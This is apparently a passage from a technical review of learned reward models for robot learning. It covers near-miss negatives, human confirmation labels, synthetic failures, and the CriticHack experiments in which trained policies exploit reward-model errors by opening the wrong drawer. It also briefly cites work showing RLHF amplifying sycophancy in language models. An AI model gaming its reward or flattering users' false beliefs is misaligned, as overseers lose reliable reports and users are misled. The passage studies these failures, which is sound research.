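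Xie and colleagues tested the classifier on a real arm with objects absent from the training images. It guided the robot to the specified arrangement more often than image-similarity measures did. The robot planned with a video prediction model, not a learned policy, and chose actions whose predicted outcome the classifier scored highly. About half of the failures on single arrangements came from this planning, not the classifier. The classifier's most common errors occurred when unfamiliar objects lay on the table.

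In a simulated test, an optimiser used the classifier's output to train policies to bend a string of beads into a shape specified by five images. The median distance from the target shape was 0.27 with the learned classifier, 0.54 with a pixel-by-pixel comparison, and 0.16 with a reward computed from the beads' true positions. On most shapes where the policy did badly, it still earned a high reward, so it was exploiting errors in the classifier.

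This outcome is consistent with how the negatives were collected. For the beads, they were successes from other tasks and 1,000 images from random actions, and none came from a policy trained to maximise the classifier's score. Few-shot learning reduces what a person must provide for a new task, but it does not protect the classifier from exploitation. Xie and colleagues suggest mining negatives and retraining, as VICE does. Few-shot learning also saves effort only when there are many related tasks. Photographing 122 arrangements first would save no effort for someone who needs a robot to insert one memory card.

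### Confirmations as labels

Many robots already practise under supervision, and the supervisor often signals when a task is done. In EvoHIL (August 2026), Zhang and colleagues turn these signals into training data. Their reward update labels a frame 1 if the person explicitly confirms it as a success, and 0 otherwise.

The classifier also gives rewards by itself when its output exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row, but these decisions never become positive labels. If it accepts a half-inserted connector and no one confirms the success, the policy gets the reward and the rollout ends, but the frame enters the training set as a negative. If the classifier's decisions did become positive labels, it could train on its own false positives as successes and grow more confident in them with every update.

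The label 0 is only provisional, because the person may have been late or may have missed the success. Zhang and colleagues express this in the terms of positive-unlabelled learning:

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image),

where q is the probability that the person confirms a success that looks like this image. If q is the same for all images, ranking images by how likely they are to be confirmed also ranks them by how likely they are to be successes. If the person tends to miss successes in one corner of the workspace, even the ranking can be wrong.

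Because the labels are imperfect, several safeguards limit each update:

- The training batches contain five provisional negatives for each confirmed success, and the algorithm varies the successes by cropping them and changing their colours.
- A penalty discourages the new classifier's outputs from moving far from those of the original one.
- An acceptance gate tests the new classifier on a quarter of the data, kept out of training. The classifier must reach a balanced accuracy of 0.92, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives it accepts and the share of negatives it rejects. On data with five negatives for each positive, a classifier that rejects everything has an ordinary accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.
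- If the classifier passes, the system moves the weights in use only 10% of the way towards the new ones.

The system never recalculates rewards already in the replay buffer. This gives the policy a stable record to learn from, but a false reward that the classifier gave early on stays in the buffer after the classifier has stopped making that mistake.

Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice during each of two training runs, with lighting as their main example of a change. They measured each classifier's balanced accuracy against human confirmations, for which random guessing gives 50%. In the first run, a small arm pushed a piece of candy. The updated classifier's accuracy dropped after each change, recovered, and ended at about 96%, while the original classifier, left fixed, ended at about 46%. In the second, longer run, the arm stowed a medicine box. The updated classifier fell to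 about 65% after a change and recovered to about 91%, while the fixed one dropped to about 40%. The fixed classifier had therefore become useless as a source of reward in the new scenes.

### Why agreement with confirmations is not accuracy

The 96% measures how well the classifier reproduces the person's confirmations. It would equal the classifier's accuracy at detecting success only if the person confirmed every successful frame and no others.

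Suppose 100 of the 1,000 frames in a test set show a success, but the person confirmed only 60 of them. The other 40 are labelled 0, perhaps because the arm blocked the person's view of the object. The table compares a classifier that recognises all 100 successes with one that has learned to reject those 40.

| | Perfect classifier | Classifier that rejects hidden successes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed frames accepted | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
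| Unconfirmed frames rejected | 900 of 940 | 940 of 940 |
| Agreement, as balanced accuracy | 97.9% | 100% |
| True successes accepted | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The worse classifier has the higher agreement. Measuring agreement doesn't reveal the opposite error either. If the person confirms cards that are a millimetre short of their seat, a classifier that accepts this near-miss agrees perfectly with the labels. Zhang and colleagues assume that confirmations are correct, and they state that they measure agreement, not accuracy.

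A good classifier can make its own labels worse. The robots run at ten frames a second, so two frames above the threshold last a fifth of a second, which leaves a person hardly any time to react. If the classifier detects a success before the person does, the rollout ends and the success may enter the data as a negative. This is a milder form of the problem VICE has with a competent policy. If training gives both classes equal total weight, the classifier's ideal output for a finished task would fall below the 0.95 threshold once more than about 5% of the provisional negatives were really successes. The classifier would then stop rewarding the finished task. That share probably stays small, since the rollout ends soon after success, but it rises if the rollouts become short.

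The updated classifier may also have been tested on frames it had trained on, which could explain some of the gap between 96% and 46%. Each measurement used up to 256 frames from all the data collected so far, which could include that classifier's training frames. The fixed classifier had not trained on any of these frames.

The policies' success rates are a better check because they do not depend on the confirmation labels. In tests under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of trials with the candy and 73% with the medicine box, compared with 70% and 47% for a version without the reward update. These gaps suggest that the updates made the reward more useful. However, each figure comes from one selected policy from one training run, and repeated runs could narrow or widen the gaps.

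### The cost of labelling and the cost of staging

Labelling means deciding whether an image or a rollout shows a success. Staging means putting the robot or the objects into a state worth labelling, which someone has to think of first. Published label counts mostly measure the work of labelling, although staging may take more effort.

An operator who holds down a button for five seconds at ten frames a second produces 50 labels with one decision. In RAQ, a person makes a separate decision for each image. *PAKT* has roughly 4,500 frames per task and RAQ used 25 queries for pushing a mug, but this does not show that labelling for *PAKT* takes 180 times as much work.

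With RAQ, nobody has to stage failures, because the policy finds the false positives itself. But the robot has to reach those states, and a person has to remain available to answer queries. The reported run times imply a query about every two and a half to five minutes, for up to four hours. Each answer takes moments, but a person who is on call for an afternoon can't do much else that needs concentration. If someone has to watch the robot for safety anyway, answering queries adds little work. EvoHIL gets its confirmations from an operator who is already supervising.

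Few projects measure how long people spend on labels, but *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) does. Three annotators marked the moments in recorded rollouts when a robot made a recoverable mistake and tried again, and each took at most 30 minutes to label a task's 30 rollouts. They skipped longer errors, such as grasping the wrong object, so the figure does not cover every kind of failure. Labelling whole rollouts this way is practical for a limited set, such as the 120 to 512 that Luo and colleagues check before training in *CriticHack*, but much less so for the 5,040 that one of their training runs produces.

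The number of labels a system needs also depends on which errors it has to catch. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a model that watches a robot and reports the stage of the task, its completion and any failure. The researchers measured the model's average precision, which is high when it ranks true cases above false ones. When they increased the training set from 52 to 100 labelled episodes, average precision rose from 88% to 92% for completed tasks and from 46% to 72% for failures. The smaller set was nearly enough for recognising success but far too small for recognising failures, probably because a task can fail in more ways than it can succeed. A project that labels mainly successes may therefore get a classifier that seems ready long before it can reject near-misses.

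A general model can sometimes label outcomes in place of a person. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) introduces VLMeg, a reward that learns from three videos of success per task. For closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking cubes, it replaced the key press a person normally uses to report success in HIL-SERL. People still corrected the robot's movements during training, though less and less often. RoboReward, tested in the same role, had trouble distinguishing near-successes from real ones, so people had to keep correcting the robot frequently, and the success rate did not improve reliably.

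The table below uses each system's own units, because a frame, a query, a confirmation and a rollout take different amounts of work. The times also measure different things, so each entry notes what its time covers.

| System | What a person labels | Number of labels | Reported time | Who must foresee the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | frames, with a button during recording | about 1,200 per task | about 5 minutes of recording | the operator, for the extra near-misses |
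| *PAKT* | frames, with a button during recording | about 4,500 per task | none | the operator, for every task |
| RAQ and VICE-RAQ, by Singh and colleagues | one frame per query | 25 to 75 per task, after 80 goal images | 90 minutes to 4 hours of robot practice | nobody, because the policy finds them |
| MT-Opt, by Kalashnikov and colleagues | staged clips, then final images of rollouts | about 5,000 images per task, some labelled by a program | about 30 minutes of filming, and none for later labels | the person filming, until the robots start to practise |
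| Few-shot goal inference, by Xie and colleagues | goal images | 5 for a new task, after 5,490 images for 122 earlier tasks | none | whoever chooses the earlier tasks |
| EvoHIL, by Zhang and colleagues | confirmations of success | no count | none | nobody, because unconfirmed frames become negatives |
| *CriticHack* check, by Luo and colleagues | whole rollouts, before training | 120 to 512 per check | none | the researcher who defines the types of failure |
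| *Beyond Monotonic Progress* | retries within whole rollouts | 30 rollouts per task | at most 30 minutes of labelling | nobody, because annotators mark what happened |

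## Can near-misses be manufactured instead of collected?

Staging failures and labelling them by hand both become impractical when one reward model has to cover thousands of tasks. Several groups now train such models, which take a video of a rollout and a written instruction and output a score for how well the robot followed the instruction. The training videos come from existing robot datasets, which contain mostly successes. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used shared collection, has about a million real demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot.

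Editing the written instruction can create failures, because the label depends on both the video and the instruction. If a video shows a robot lifting a red block, changing the instruction from "lift the red block" to "lift the blue block" turns a success into a wrong-object failure without running the robot again.

### New instructions and shortened videos

For RoboReward (January 2026), Lee and colleagues made failures from successful videos in two ways. One is counterfactual relabelling, in which a vision-language model describes a video in detail and a language model then proposes other instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, "Place the pepper on the shelf" counts as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper, while "Clean the pot" counts as no success.

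Clipping keeps the original instruction and cuts the video off at an early, middle or late point. A clip might end with the pepper in the air, halfway to the pot.

Each video-instruction pair gets a score from 1 to 5. The table gives the rubric, with invented examples for the instruction "put the pepper in the pot".

| Score | Meaning | Example of the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change that matters to the goal | the pepper is where it started |
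| 2 | a small but insufficient change | the pepper has moved a little towards the pot |
| 3 | good progress, but a major requirement is unmet | the pepper is on the stove beside the pot |
| 4 | nearly complete, with one minor requirement unmet | the pepper is in the pot, but its stem hangs over the rim |
| 5 | all requirements met | the pepper is in the pot |

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after a simulation experiment. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can apply them more consistently.

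Both methods can produce wrong labels. If the language model generates the instruction "put the vegetable in the pot", the video still shows a success. A late clip may show the finished task if the operator kept recording for a few seconds afterwards. A vision-language model therefore checks every example and rejects it if the instruction doesn't fit the scene or the score doesn't match the rubric. Some errors probably survive, so people checked every example in the test set, though not in the training set.

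The model may also learn to recognise the style of the synthetic instructions. People typed the original ones, sometimes with errors such as "palce dishes in the dish rack". If only successes had typing errors, a network could treat the errors as a sign of success. Lee and colleagues had a language model correct the spelling and grammar, which removes at least this clue.

The finished dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. It also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies on tasks they choose and score each rollout.

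### What the synthetic negatives did for RoboReward

Without synthetic negatives, the trained RoboReward model had an average error of 1.45 points on the five-point scale, worse than the 1.032 of the same model before any robot training. This is probably because every Open X-Embodiment video in the training set then had a score of 5, so the model learned to give high scores in those scenes. Relabelling alone gave an error of 1.075, about the same as before robot training, and adding clipping lowered it to 0.845, so clipping accounts for much of the benefit.

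These figures overstate how well the method prepares a model for real failures. Outside RoboArena, the test failures were made by the same relabelling and clipping as the training failures. On the RoboArena rollouts, the synthetic negatives made almost no difference, but the models trained with and without them had both also trained on real RoboArena failures. Lee and colleagues did not train a model whose only negatives were synthetic, which would have shown whether synthetic negatives can replace real ones.

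The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 models compared, at 0.665, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Average error doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, since scoring a 4 as a 5 counts the same as scoring a 5 as a 4.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy matters for training policies. They saved versions of one model at different stages of its training, from untrained to fully trained, and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. The reward model's accuracy correlated with the policy's performance at r = 0.83, so accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance. However, all the versions came from the same model and one kind of training data, and a correlation across such a wide range of accuracy is of little use for comparing two good models that make different kinds of mistakes.

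On a real arm, Lee and colleagues improved a pretrained policy with three sources of reward. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was much more useful than the general robotics model but less useful than a person. The two models differ in size, design and all their training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic negatives.

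### Choosing a wrong instruction that is nearly right

If a video shows a robot lifting a red block, "open the drawer" is an easy negative. The model can reject it because no drawer is visible or the arm never goes near one. To reject "lift the blue block", the model has to identify which block the robot lifted.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from swaps of this second kind. They sorted the 34 tasks of a simulated benchmark into six types, such as lifting, rotating and pushing. Half of the videos are paired with their correct instruction, and the other half with an instruction from another task of the same type. For example, a video of a red block turning right might be paired with "Rotate the red block left", so a single frame is not enough to spot the failure. The wrong instructions come from the dataset itself, so they have the same style as the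 right ones.

The researchers then trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to output "success" or "fail". They attached three small classifiers to different layers of the model and combined their outputs with the model's own in a weighted vote. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply the following counts for a test with one camera view.

| Model | Successes accepted, of 106 | False positives, of 97 failures |
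|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 (25%) | 6 (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 98 (92%) | 57 (59%) |
| I-FailSense's base model, before training | 63 (59%) | 64 (66%) |
| I-FailSense | 100 (94%) | 13 (13%) |

GPT-4o had fewer false positives than I-FailSense, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL accepted almost every success and more than half of the near-misses. Training on the swapped instructions cut the base model's false-positive rate from 66% to 13%, and the model also accepted more of the successes.

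The improvement did not carry over well to real robots. Grislain and colleagues made a second test from real videos, with 138 successes and 138 mismatched pairs. With two camera views, the model trained only in simulation accepted 32% of the successes and 8% of the failures. Training the small classifiers on 6,000 real pairs instead raised those figures to 70% and 21%. Qwen2.5-VL, with no special training, accepted 60% of the successes and 9% of the failures.

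### When the wrong instruction is partly right

Suppose a dataset contains demonstrations of "put the bottle on the rack" and "put the bottle in the cabinet". Until the robot has grasped the bottle, the right movements are the same for both. If every rack video counted as a failure for the cabinet instruction from its first frame, a reward model that scores short stretches of movement would wrongly learn to penalise reaching for the bottle.

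Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, deal with this by limiting how similar the two cases may be. Their model scores a triple: an instruction, the current observation and the next short sequence of actions. To decide whether a different instruction makes a good negative, the algorithm looks through the demonstrations for that instruction and finds the moment that best matches the current one. The similarity is

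S = max [ (similarity of the observations) × (similarity of the actions) ],

where the maximum is over all moments in those demonstrations. Each similarity is based on the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity of the actions is a product over the steps of the sequence, so it drops quickly: ten steps with a cosine of 0.98 each give 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

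The algorithm uses the new instruction as a negative only if S lies between a lower and an upper limit. With invented limits of 0.5 and 0.9, the bottle example works like this:

- While the robot reaches for the bottle, the cabinet demonstrations contain an almost identical moment. S might be 0.97, so the algorithm does not create a negative.
- As the arm begins to turn towards the rack, the scene still looks the same but the actions differ. S might be 0.7, and the cabinet instruction becomes a hard negative.
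- For "switch on the stove", the best match might have S = 0.1. This negative would be too easy to teach much, and the algorithm leaves it out.

The algorithm also creates triples that keep the observation but take both the instruction and the actions from another demonstration. These triples may well be correct. If the robot is holding the bottle, for example, the cabinet instruction with actions from a cabinet demonstration could be right. Kondoh and colleagues therefore treat these triples as unlabelled, using the kind of positive-unlabelled loss that Xu and Denil used for a robot's visited states.

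The reward combines this score with that of a discriminator that separates the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. Kondoh and colleagues then trained policies on stored data alone. They measured success in eight simulated settings where objects had been moved or the task changed. Averaging their results gives 26% for plain imitation, 34% for reinforcement learning without relabelling, and 41% for the full method, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on relabelling. Treating the ambiguous triples as unlabelled, instead of leaving them out, raised the average by less than one percentage point. The published comparisons do not vary the similarity limits, so the benefit of those limits is unknown.

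On a real robot, the full method beat imitation on all four tasks. For example, it scored 85% on putting dishes in a rack, against 60% for imitation. Each figure comes from ten trials. These results provide little evidence about exploitation, because the policy only learned to imitate actions from the demonstrations, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated value. It could not try a strange arm pose and discover that the reward model scored it highly.

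### Comparing two rollouts instead of scoring one

Real failures are hard to score even when a dataset contains them. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a pen holder, drops it, picks it up and drops it again, someone has to decide how much progress each frame represents. Judging that a successful rollout is better than the failed one is much easier.

*Robometer* (March 2026) uses such comparisons. The model receives an instruction and two videos and estimates the probability q that the first video fulfils the instruction better. The loss is −log q if it does and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. For successful videos, the model also learns to predict progress, which rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. An unscored failure can therefore contribute to training as the worse half of a pair. A program builds the pairs in three ways:

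- **Different quality.** Both videos show attempts at the same instruction, such as a demonstration and a failed attempt.
- **Different tasks.** The videos come from two tasks, and the program picks one of their instructions. The video for the other task loses the comparison and gets a progress score of 0 throughout.
- **Reversed video.** The program plays part of a success backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and pairs this with the normal version. Progress falls during the reversed part.

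All videos have the same number of frames when the model sees them, so it can't use length as a clue to quality.

The training set contains more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot and from people. About 140,000 come from datasets that include failures, and nearly three-quarters of these are simulated. The set also includes RoboReward's training data, with its relabelled instructions. Many recordings continue after the task is finished, which would make the progress labels wrong. The researchers looked at ten videos from each source to estimate where the task ends, which took about two minutes per source. Where the endings varied too much, they used the videos only for comparisons.

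They then measured how much each ingredient adds on unfamiliar scenes from several universities. The ranking score in the table is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The gap is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Follows progress in successes | Ranks rollouts by quality | Gap between success and failure |
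|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means that about 66% of the pairs are in the right order, 0.54 means 77%, and 0.64 means 82%. Comparisons made without any failed rollouts provided about 70% of the total improvement, and failed rollouts added the rest. The first column barely changes, so a test that uses only successful videos would have given all three models nearly the same score, although the first model hardly separates successes from failures.

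The same pattern appeared in a smaller simulation experiment, where the researchers made failures by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to each action. Adding 1,929 of these failures raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92. Policies trained with reinforcement learning on two new simulated tasks also learned faster with the resulting reward than with rewards from the two reduced versions. Noisy replays are easy to produce, and unlike reversed videos, they show what happens when a grasp slips.

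### Simulating missed grasps, drops and collisions

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that a relabelled or shortened video of a success shows no physical failure, such as a missed grasp, a dropped object or a collision. They therefore cause failures on purpose in new simulator rollouts.

Their program divides a task into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. It chooses a grasp, plans the motion and then disturbs one phase:

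- For a missed grasp, it shifts the target position so that the gripper closes on air.
- For a drop, it adds random rotations while the robot is carrying the object.
- For a collision, it plans the path with collision avoidance switched off.

The program also produces rollouts with jerky movements and a few in which the robot hits something, recovers and finishes the task. It can label every frame because the simulator provides the time of each event. In a rollout with a missed grasp, the reward rises as the gripper approaches the object, peaks when the gripper closes and then falls.

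The disturbance doesn't always cause the intended failure. A gripper that aims slightly to one side may still catch the object, making the label "missed grasp" wrong. The program therefore keeps a rollout labeled as a missed grasp only if the object has hardly moved. Other failure types have their own checks.

The dataset has 26,579 rollouts. This program produced 12,481 of them, including roughly 2,500 missed grasps, 2,500 collisions and 2,300 drops, but only 255 recoveries. The rest come from other simulated datasets and from about 3,000 real rollouts, half of them failures.

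On a scale from 0 to 1, DenseReward's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model. That comparison favours DenseReward because the test labels follow its own rules for how fast the reward should rise and fall. On the real videos, DenseReward's error was 0.259, about three times its overall average.

Removing all failures from the training set raised the error from 0.081 to 0.131. This shows that failures help, but not that simulated failures are better than relabelled successes, because Fang and colleagues removed the real failures along with the simulated ones. Failures make up more than half of the dataset, so the model trained without them probably had far less data. To support their objection, they would have to replace the simulated failures with the same number of relabelled or clipped successes, and they report no such test.

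DenseReward was also tested on a real arm, with its score added to the policy's reward. Success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket, with ten trials for each figure. The learning algorithm still received a separate signal when the task was complete, which limits what a policy can gain from the model's mistakes. The results therefore support using DenseReward alongside a reliable success signal, not in place of one.

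### Do reward models need real failures?

Tian and colleagues go further in their position paper of June 2026. They argue that reward models need recordings of real robots behaving badly, including clumsy and dangerous behaviour. To support this, they tested three kinds of reward model on real rollouts from RoboArena:

- ReWiND learns from successful videos and from altered versions of them that serve as failures.
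- GVL asks a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to analyse the frames and score the progress.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on progress labels that a program constructs.

Human evaluators scored several rollouts of each task. For every pair with different scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether each model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators. Guessing would be right half the time. The three models were right for 72% to 77% of pairs on picking up and placing objects. Their accuracy was in the low or middle 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and between 52% and 62% on using tools.

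Two videos show these errors. In one, a robot has to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocks the lid into the bowl, but all three models give high rewards. In the other, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and spills some beside it, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. Relabelling or clipping a clean demonstration could not produce the first failure, because the recording contains no collision.

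Part of the low accuracy may come from the scoring method. Tian and colleagues summed the reward over all frames of a rollout. If rollouts differ in length, a robot that hovers near the goal for a long time can collect a higher total than one that finishes quickly. The human scores reflect safety and quality as well as success, which is a harder standard than most reward models are designed for. The test also did not include RoboReward, Robometer or DenseReward, so it shows the weakness of only some synthetic failures.

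Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure, without retraining it, before asking it to score a new rollout. They compared written descriptions of typical failures with descriptions plus real videos, and with videos that also had a reward for each frame. With real failure videos, the model's rankings agreed more closely with human rankings, and it made fewer serious false positives. Seeing failures therefore helped more than reading about them, but Tian and colleagues didn't compare real failures with simulated ones, and they call for better ways to generate synthetic examples of bad behaviour.

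The best evidence that training doesn't strictly require physical failures comes from I-FailSense. Grislain and colleagues tested it on 400 simulated failures, about 85% of them physical, such as slips and missed grasps. The model had trained only on swapped instructions, in a different simulator, but it detected 89% of the failures. Models trained on these kinds of failure detected about 70%. However, the test contained no successes, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On real videos, the simulation-trained model rejected 68% of the successes, so some of its 89% may reflect a tendency to reject anything unfamiliar.

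SOLE-R1, by Schroeder and colleagues, provides evidence on the other side. Policies exploited it more when its training data included reversed videos but no failed rollouts. The missing rollouts were simulated, so the result supports using physical failures in general but doesn't settle whether they have to come from a real robot. Together with the Robometer results, it suggests that altered successes provide much of the benefit and that adding physical failures helps further.

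### Why researchers make failures anyway

The main argument for synthesis is scale. If a real rollout takes one minute, including resetting the scene, collecting as many rollouts as RoboReward has training examples would take one robot about 750 hours, and someone would then have to score them. Lee and colleagues needed people only to check the test set. Their process makes several calls to large models for each example, and they consider it too slow to run while a policy is learning, so they generate the data once and train a smaller model on it. Simulation also makes it possible to collect examples of collisions without breaking anything.

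Each method covers different failures, as the table shows.

| Failure | New instruction | Shortened or reversed video | Simulation, as in DenseReward | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves the wrong object | yes | no | possible, but not among its types | yes |
| The robot stops halfway | no | yes | possible, but not among its types | yes |
| The gripper misses or drops the object | no | no | yes | yes |
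| The robot finishes but hits something on the way | no | no | a few cases | yes |
| The arm finds an odd pose that this reward model scores highly | no | no | no | only if the policy trained on this model |

Even where a method covers a type of failure, the model may not learn to reject it reliably. RoboReward trained on thousands of mismatched instructions, yet it still rewarded a policy for moving the wrong object.

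A classifier for a single task gains less from these methods. A network that detects only whether a memory card is seated has no instruction input, so there is nothing to relabel. Clipping a successful insertion gives frames of an upright card in the right slot, which ordinary recordings already contain, but it can't produce a tilted card or one in the neighbouring slot. A simulator could, if it modelled the contact between card and slot accurately enough, but DenseReward's failures all come from picking up and placing objects. It is still easier to spend a few minutes staging these near-misses by hand.

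## Can an accurate classifier still reward near-misses?

Engineers usually check a reward model by testing whether it separates recorded successes from recorded failures and by watching whether the policy's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (October 2026) describes experiments in which reward models passed both checks while the policy learned to act on the wrong object almost as often as on the right one.

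### Two tasks with a wrong object in reach

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the rollout counts as a wrong-object failure. Any other failed rollout counts as an "other failure", and in most of these the arm achieves little.

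In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby is either blue or a very similar red. Stacking the decoy counts as the wrong-object failure.

Luo and colleagues started from policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. The simulator's own record of drawer and cube positions supplied the outcome labels, and the reward models had no access to it. On the drawer task, the researchers first compared four rewards:

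- Robometer's probability of success at the last of eight video frames.
- A recipe from *Robometer* for training robots, which charges the policy for every step, adds the model's progress score, and ends the rollout once the success probability exceeds 0.6.
- RoboReward's score from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The true completion of the task, which is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1.

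The last reward is the control, because training might make an arm better at pulling any drawer, and this would increase wrong-object failures even with a perfect reward.

### Success and wrong-object failures rose together

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed with training, in percentage points.

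| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards made the robot more successful but also increased wrong-object failures by about 11 points. When true completion was the reward, the increase was small enough to be chance. The starting policy, layout and training method were the same throughout, so the learned rewards caused the difference. Three more runs with Robometer and three with true completion gave much the same result.

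Even the 10-point rise in success across all eight Robometer runs overstates the improvement, because in about half of the extra successes the arm also pulled the upper drawer well out. With true completion, this happened in about a quarter of the extra successes.

Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy, which had already had some training with both reward models, on a different drawer layout. They compared its behaviour from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Over five runs, 302 rollouts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the opposite way. Training mostly replaced fruitless attempts with confident ones, some of them at the wrong drawer. The success rate rose, so tracking it alone would have missed the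 new wrong-object failures.

The simulation-trained policies then ran, without further training, on a real arm with a cabinet built to the same dimensions, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the effect carried over to the robot, but its size there is uncertain.

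### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

Researchers often measure how well a score separates two groups by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted at every threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

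On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks respectable. But every failure in the comparison is either a wrong-object failure (W) or an other failure (N), so the overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(W) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(N),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ = 72/424 ≈ 0.17. The reported values give

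0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

Robometer easily distinguished successes from fruitless attempts, but it did little better than chance at distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC depends mostly on the first comparison. It would have been 0.93 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure below every success, and still 0.76 if it had ranked them all above every success.

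With the second starting policy, the classifier usually scored wrong-object failures higher than successes. Across 20,992 rollouts from that policy and its trained versions, the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures, so watching those videos would have revealed a problem that was not apparent from the overall AUROC.

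To test what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores dropped almost to zero, so the model was using the instruction to identify the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin, with scores of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top drawer on its five-point scale. Both models detected that a drawer had opened, but neither reliably matched the drawer to the instruction. Their training had included videos paired with wrong instructions, but many of those pairs were easy negatives that named a different kind of task.

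### Which outcomes become more common

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to outscore a success to become more common. It only has to outscore the rollouts that it can replace. The argument starts from a standard way of describing reinforcement learning, in which the new policy π earns as much reward as it can without moving too far from the starting policy π₀. It maximises

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π, π₀).

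KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] over rollouts τ drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The probabilities of all rollouts must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total, which means that r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] has the same value for every rollout. Rearranging gives

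π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

The best policy therefore keeps the old rollouts and reweights them by the exponential of their reward. For a category of outcome c, such as wrong-object failures, the new share is the old share multiplied by

(average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all rollouts).

Under weak optimisation, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

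p₀(c) × [1 + (mean reward in c − mean reward of all rollouts)/β].

A category's share grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean and shrinks if it is below. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also found that the shift is largest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or disagree. The first-order change for a category with share p is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is close to zero if the starting policy almost never or almost always produces that outcome.

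In the drawer task, Robometer's mean reward was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. The table uses the approximation with 1/β = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. The mean of 0.18 for the remaining failures was calculated from the other figures.

| Outcome | Mean reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
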